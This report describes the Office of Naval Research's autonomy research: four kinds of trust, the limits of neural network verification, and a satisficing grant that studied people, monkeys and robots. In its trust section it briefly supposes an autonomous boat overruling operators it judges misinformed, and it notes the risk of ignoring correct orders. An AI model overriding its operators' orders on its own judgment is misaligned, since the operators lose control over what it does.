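ONR's description of the human role has changed more. In the archived plan, ONR sought "dynamically changing levels of autonomy". By 2019 Stack wanted to stop trying to quantify autonomy, because it has too many dimensions to fit on one scale, and to ask instead which tasks to give the machine. ONR's current challenge on human interaction takes this approach, although the phrase "higher levels of autonomy" still appears elsewhere on the page.

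Verification was one item under distributed collaboration in the archived plan, and it too is now a challenge of its own. The plan covered all of ONR's autonomy work, so some of these differences may be due to its wider scope. But the interest in verification extends beyond Steinberg's program. ONR's latest science and technology strategy (Office of Naval Research, 2026) includes testing, verification and validation among its research areas for AI and autonomy.

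### Four kinds of trust

Verification matters to the Navy partly because people have to decide whether to rely on machines that they can't test in every situation. Stack divided the trust involved into four kinds:

- **Individual trust:** Will the operator use the system?
- **Institutional trust:** Will the organization accept it and buy it?
- **Coalition trust:** Will one country's systems follow another's rules of engagement?
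- **Machine trust in humans:** Should a machine trust people who have a poor or mistaken picture of the situation?

The Department of the Navy argued in 2021 that individual trust requires close contact between users and developers, while institutional trust requires new ways to assure that systems are safe and reliable. Verification mainly helps with institutional trust. An operator who has never seen the proof may still refuse to use a verified vehicle, or may rely on it for a task the proof didn't cover.

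Machine trust in humans is the most difficult of the four. An operator with a day-old map might order a boat into a channel where the boat has just detected a barrier. Obeying could destroy the boat, but a boat that can overrule operators it judges to be misinformed will sometimes ignore a correct order. ONR's research on two-way comprehension could help by letting the boat report the barrier and check the order with the operator, if it can reach them in time.

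### How much can engineers verify?

To verify a system is to show that it meets a specification. For a neural network f, the specification often has this form:

for every input x in a set X, the output f(x) is in a safe set Y

A test checks some of the inputs in X, while a proof covers all of them.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) call neural network verification "an open problem" in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Seven tools competed to prove or disprove specifications for neural networks. The winner settled 2,575 cases in the main track without a recorded error, so verification already works on many well-defined problems. One image classifier had 138 million parameters, but its specifications only concerned changes to the pixels of selected images.

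A safety certificate for a controller has to hold across its whole operating range. The competition included nine control tasks of this kind, each with two to six state variables. An undersea vehicle needs about twelve to describe its position, orientation and motion. If engineers divided each variable's range into ten parts, six variables would give a million combinations and twelve would give a trillion. Good verification tools don't check every combination, but size is still a problem for them. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) describes exact methods as difficult to scale to large state spaces and deeper networks. It proposes training the controller and its certificate together to make the result easier to verify.

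Verification of perception is even further from naval conditions. Kaulen and colleagues describe one set of problems in which the tools had to verify that an indoor vision system would still recognize objects after the camera moved by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimeter, whereas a camera on a boat moves much farther with every wave.

Researchers are also working on whole control loops, in which a network's output affects what it senses next. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four tools to 12 such benchmarks. The example closest to ONR's problem, described by Farrell and colleagues, is a low-cost undersea vehicle that follows a pipe or cable. Researchers verified the networks that interpret its sonar images, and they also verified some aspects of the complete control loop. This is progress under difficult conditions, but the vehicle works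 alone on a narrow task.

Larger computers won't solve the problem of outdated assumptions. Many specifications have the form "if A holds, the system guarantees G". If A becomes false during the mission, the proof is still correct but no longer guarantees G. If A consists of three independent facts, each with the 10-day half-life used earlier, the chance that all three still hold after 60 days is about one in 262,000. Farrell and colleagues also warn that a change in surroundings can invalidate earlier verification.

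One response is to monitor the assumptions during the mission and switch to a simpler, safer behavior when one fails. That requires the vehicle to detect the failure and have somewhere safe to go. An undersea vehicle beneath ice, for example, can't surface.

Stack wanted verification to cover "both safety & mission competence", since a vehicle that never leaves the pier is safe but useless. Competence is often harder to specify than safety. Engineers can write "stay 50 meters from other vessels" as an inequality, but what counts as searching the bay properly depends on the seabed, the target and the time available. They can combine proofs about individual components with simulation, sea trials and monitoring, but Farrell and colleagues consider it an open question how to turn such different kinds of evidence into one defensible argument that the whole system is safe.

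## How did solicitations turn the problems into funded research?

ONR turned parts of Steinberg's agenda into research by publishing them as topics in funding calls. One example is special notice 13-SN-0005, "Basic Research Challenges in the Science of Autonomy", from the winter of 2012–13. It had five topics, and Steinberg was one of its two contacts. A team from Duke and Cornell worked on one topic, satisficing, and published experiments on people, monkeys and robots between 2016 and 2024.

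### Five topics and a short deadline

The Office of Naval Research wanted basic research on all five topics to begin in fiscal 2013:

- Satisficing, or how people, animals and machines make fast decisions with limited data.
- Ways to represent what a machine perceives so that people can use it. For example, a vehicle might turn a million laser measurements into a sketch of a harbor with the label "small boat behind the pier".
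- Mental simulation, in which a robot works out what an action would do before taking it. A robot hand might simulate whether a cup will tip over before it pushes the cup. ONR saw this as a way to unify perception, reasoning and control, which engineers often build separately.
- Structured machine learning for understanding scenes. Structured methods use the relations between objects as well as the objects themselves, so a blurry shape is more likely to be a boat if it has a wake behind it.
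- Integrated autonomy for long operations, which would combine abilities such as planning, learning and fault handling in one system.

The Office of Naval Research (ONR) had not dropped the research, although the December 2012 postings carry the label "Cancellation". ONR explained that it had mistakenly posted the notice on FedBizOpps, the federal website for contracts, when the call was only for grants. ONR's *Special Notices*, an archived list of its calls, dates the notice January 9, 2013, with white papers due on February 1 and full proposals on March 18. The number and title match December's and the list shows no amendments, so the five topics probably stayed the same.

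Researchers had 23 days between the January publication and the white paper deadline. That was short but not unusual for ONR, which had allowed 23 days for a 2011 call on machine reasoning and 34 days for a 2012 call on decentralized optimization. Such deadlines favor teams that already know each other and have an idea ready.

ONR used the same format for a broader subject in *Advancing Artificial Intelligence for the Naval Domain*, a special notice for basic research under its 2018 long-range announcement. It is unclear whether Steinberg helped write it, or which MURI topics he may have led.

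### From the call to a grant

The robot study from the satisficing work is *Heuristic satisficing inferential decision making in human and robot active perception* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). Its funding statement credits ONR's Science of Autonomy program and grant N00014-13-1-0561. The "13" stands for fiscal 2013, when ONR wanted the new research to begin. The same grant helped fund a study of monkeys, so the team's work covered all three parts of ONR's phrase "Human, Animal, and Engineered Autonomous Systems". Neither paper names the special notice, but the dates and subjects match so closely that the grant probably came from it.

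The link is less direct for the team's first experiments on people. Hanna Oh ran them as a doctoral student at Duke, and in the dissertation that reports them she thanked collaborators but no funder. The experiments were probably part of the same project, because Chen and colleagues later used the data under the ONR grant and four of Oh's coauthors also worked on the robot study.

### What people ignore when they have half a second

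Oh, Beck and colleagues studied which information people leave out when they have too little time to use all of it (*Satisficing in split-second decision making is characterized by strategic cue discounting*, 2016). Oh's *Cognitive and Neural Mechanisms of Adaptive Satisficing Decision Making* (2017) describes the three experiments in detail.

Online volunteers saw two objects at a time and chose the one they thought more likely to win. The objects differed in up to four cues: color, shape, outline and the direction of the lines inside. Each cue had a better and a worse version, such as blue and red, and volunteers had to learn by trial and error which was which. The cues also differed in importance, with weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If s is the total weight of the cues that favor object A minus the total weight of those that favor object B, the chance that A wins is

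P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−s))

Suppose A is better on the most important cue, B is better on the next two, and they are equal on the last. Then s = 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.2, and A wins only 39% of the time, so someone who looked only at the most important cue would pick the less likely winner.

Each volunteer completed 240 learning trials, then 240 with little time pressure, and then 240 with a much shorter time limit. Oh compared their choices with 16 possible strategies, which covered every combination of cues. In the table, a correct choice is the object with the higher total weight, whether or not it won.

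| Experiment | People analyzed | Time limit | Correct choices | Likeliest group strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: cues combined in one object | 43 | 2 s, then 0.75 s | 74%, then 72% | All four cues, then the best three |
| 2: cues combined in one object | 36 | 2 s, then 0.5 s | 71%, then 64% | All four cues, then the best two |
| 3: cues shown as separate pictures | 39 | 3 s, then 0.75 s | 74%, then 63% | No clear winner, then the best one |

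Oh called this pattern "drop-the-worst". It's a sensible way to save time because the weakest cue rarely matters. In this task, that cue can break a tie between the other three or create one, but it can't reverse the choice they point to. It was the only difference between the objects in 16 of every 240 trials. Someone who ignored it and guessed on those trials would get about eight wrong, so accuracy would fall by about three percentage points.

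There is good evidence that people had stopped using the weaker cues, rather than trying to use every cue and running out of time. Oh tested this with trials on which the most important cues were the same for both objects, so only the weaker ones could help. In the second experiment, accuracy on these trials fell from 59.5% to 49.3%, which is no better than guessing. Yet people answered after 369 milliseconds on average, well before the 500-millisecond limit.

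The evidence from the first experiment is weaker. When only the least important cue differed, people were right 58.9% of the time without pressure and 59.6% with it. If everyone had dropped the cue, the second figure should have been about 50%. Each person saw only 16 such trials per phase, so the test could easily have missed a change in some people.

The fast trials always came last, so volunteers might also have done worse because they were tired or bored. But accuracy barely fell in the first experiment, which was just as long as the second, so fatigue is unlikely to be the main explanation.

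Most volunteers didn't know how they were deciding. They could usually say which version of each cue was better, but in the first experiment only five of the 43 correctly described their strategies in both the slow and fast phases. An engineer who wants to copy how experts decide under pressure therefore has to infer their strategies from what they do rather than rely on interviews.

### Brains and monkeys

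The Duke researchers followed these experiments with a brain-imaging study, *Probabilistic inference under time pressure leads to a cortical-to-subcortical shift in decision* (Oh-Descher, Beck and colleagues, 2017). When people had less time, activity related to weighing the cues shifted from the brain's outer layer to deeper structures.

*Probabilistic inferential decision-making under time pressure in rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta)* (Toader, Rao and colleagues, 2019) tested two monkeys on nearly the same task. The monkeys touched a screen to choose an object and could earn water. Slow sessions allowed about two seconds per choice, and fast ones allowed half a second or less. Both monkeys learned the weights, and both became less accurate under time pressure. One dropped the weakest cue, as people had, but both treated the two best cues as about equally important, which the researchers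 had not seen in people.

Toader and colleagues advised caution in using macaques as models of human satisficing. The study used only two animals, so it can show that a monkey can satisfice this way but not how common the strategy is.

### A rule for dropping cues

Chen and colleagues turned the human results into rules that a computer could follow. The rule that came closest to the number of cues people used first ranks the cues by how strongly they point to one answer. It then chooses the number of cues, i, that gives the highest value of

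γⁱ × |v₁ + v₂ + … + vᵢ|, where γ = exp(−λ/t)

Here v₁ to vᵢ are the strengths of the cues, t is the time allowed, and λ sets how heavily time pressure counts. This version assumes both answers were equally likely beforehand. Each extra cue adds evidence but also multiplies the score by another γ, which is less than one and shrinks as the allowed time gets shorter.

For example, suppose four cues with strengths 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 all favor the same answer, and λ is 0.17 seconds. The highest score in each row is in bold.

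| Time allowed | One cue | Two cues | Three cues | Four cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.73 | 1.18 | 1.39 | **1.42** |
| 0.75 s | 0.64 | 0.89 | **0.91** | 0.81 |
| 0.5 s | 0.57 | **0.71** | 0.65 | 0.51 |

With this λ, chosen for the example, the rule drops cues just as people did in the first two experiments.

The researchers then tested their rules on a public dataset of cars rated acceptable or not based on six features. They trained on 1,228 cars and tested on 500. With 75% of the full time, the rules used fewer features than a standard classifier that always used all six, but classified the cars more accurately.

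Chen and colleagues were too generous in calling the standard classifier "Bayes optimal". It was a naive Bayes classifier, which assumes that features are independent once the answer is known. If two features carry much of the same information, the classifier counts that information twice, and dropping one can help. The result therefore shows that ignoring information can beat a method with a false assumption, but not that satisficing can beat the best possible use of all the information.

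### Hunting for treasure in fog

The team's main test for robots was a treasure hunt, in which a robot with a camera has to find objects among obstacles and decide which ones are treasures. It can look at an object's features one at a time, but each look has a cost. The value of a look is how much it reduces uncertainty:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where Y is whether the object is a treasure, X is the feature, and H measures uncertainty in bits. If an object has a 50% chance of being a treasure, H is one bit. If seeing its color would leave the robot 90% sure either way, H falls to 0.47 bits, so the look is worth 0.53 bits.

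A standard planner searches for the route and set of looks that give the most information after subtracting penalties for travel and looking. Chen and colleagues used two kinds of planner. Cell decomposition divides the open space into regions and plans a path through them, while a probabilistic roadmap connects randomly sampled points into a network of possible paths.

To see how people handle the same problem, the team put six volunteers in a virtual reality room for 54 trials. In one condition, volunteers could see only 30 features across 30 objects, or about one per object. They responded by traveling farther for valuable information and taking fewer looks. But the standard planners did better than the volunteers on all four of the team's measures, including travel efficiency and the number of objects classified. A fixed limit on looks is easy to write into a planner's equations, so there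 was little reason to replace the planner with human rules of thumb.

Fog was much harder for the planners. It cut visibility to about one meter in a simulated space 20 meters across, so a robot often had nothing in view to plan around. The best volunteers kept exploring anyway, and the team built an algorithm called AdaptiveSwitch from their habits:

1. If an object is close enough to examine, examine it.
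2. If an object is visible but farther away, go to it.
3. If nothing is visible, follow a wall, sweep the area or wander at random.
4. If that method finds nothing after a set number of steps, make it less likely and choose again.

The researchers ran AdaptiveSwitch in simulations of the 18 layouts they had used with people. The standard planners struggled to move and classify objects, while AdaptiveSwitch classified slightly more objects than the volunteers and traveled less. It also beat the planners in four new layouts, although those simulations assumed the robot never missed an object in view or misread its features.

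Switching between methods helped robots find more objects. In six further simulated layouts with 70 objects in total, AdaptiveSwitch found all 70, while a robot that only wandered at random found 56 and one that only swept the area found 37. The single-method robots sometimes got stuck in patterns of movement and stopped finding objects.

The researchers also filled a plastic box about three meters long with real fog and sent a small wheeled robot through three layouts. They compared AdaptiveSwitch with a simpler rule that mostly drove the robot forward and occasionally turned it. With five runs per layout, the robot found every object under both rules. In the first layout, it traveled an average of 6.4 meters with AdaptiveSwitch and 8.4 with the simpler rule, but distances with the simpler rule varied by about two meters, so five runs are too few to be confident of the difference. The gaps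 were larger in the other two layouts.

According to the paper's abstract, the new algorithms beat standard planners in both simulations and physical experiments. In real fog, however, the team compared only the two rules of thumb, so the evidence against standard planners comes from simulation. Even in simulation, planners that rely on seeing ahead are easy to beat in fog. A planner that builds its map as it goes would be a harder test. Chen and colleagues cite several such methods but did not include one.

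The results still give a useful answer to ONR's question about when machines should satisfice. The planners did better when the difficulty was a known spending limit, and the rules of thumb did better when the robot could see too little to plan. A naval vehicle might therefore need both, along with a way to detect when its model of its surroundings has become too poor for planning.

### A new field or a new label?

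Funding calls like this one can bring researchers together on problems they would not otherwise have studied. But researchers also have a strong incentive to describe their existing work in the language of the latest call, and a program officer may find it hard to tell which proposals offer new work.

The satisficing project has elements of both. Silvia Ferrari, the engineer who led the robot work, had published on robot treasure hunts in 2009, four years before the grant. The problem dates back to a 1975 paper on searching for Spanish treasure, written by Joseph Kadane and Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced satisficing. ONR had also recently issued calls on computational methods for decision-making, so a team with a planning algorithm could have proposed it under more than one call.

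The experiments on people and monkeys are harder to explain as relabeling. The monkey study involved researchers from biomedical engineering, psychology and neuroscience, neurobiology, and mechanical and aerospace engineering. The monkeys performed the psychologists' task almost unchanged, and the engineers based rules for robots on the choices people made. Oh thanked Ferrari, neuroscientist Marc Sommer and neurobiologist Jeff Beck for having "enabled the satisficing project". This suggests the collaboration made a real difference to the research, though the team might have formed without ONR.

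The grant probably combined existing lines of research in a new way, which is a reasonable result for a basic research program but much less than creating a field. Better evidence of a new field would be if groups without ONR funding adopted the team's methods, or if the other four topics led to similar collaborations.
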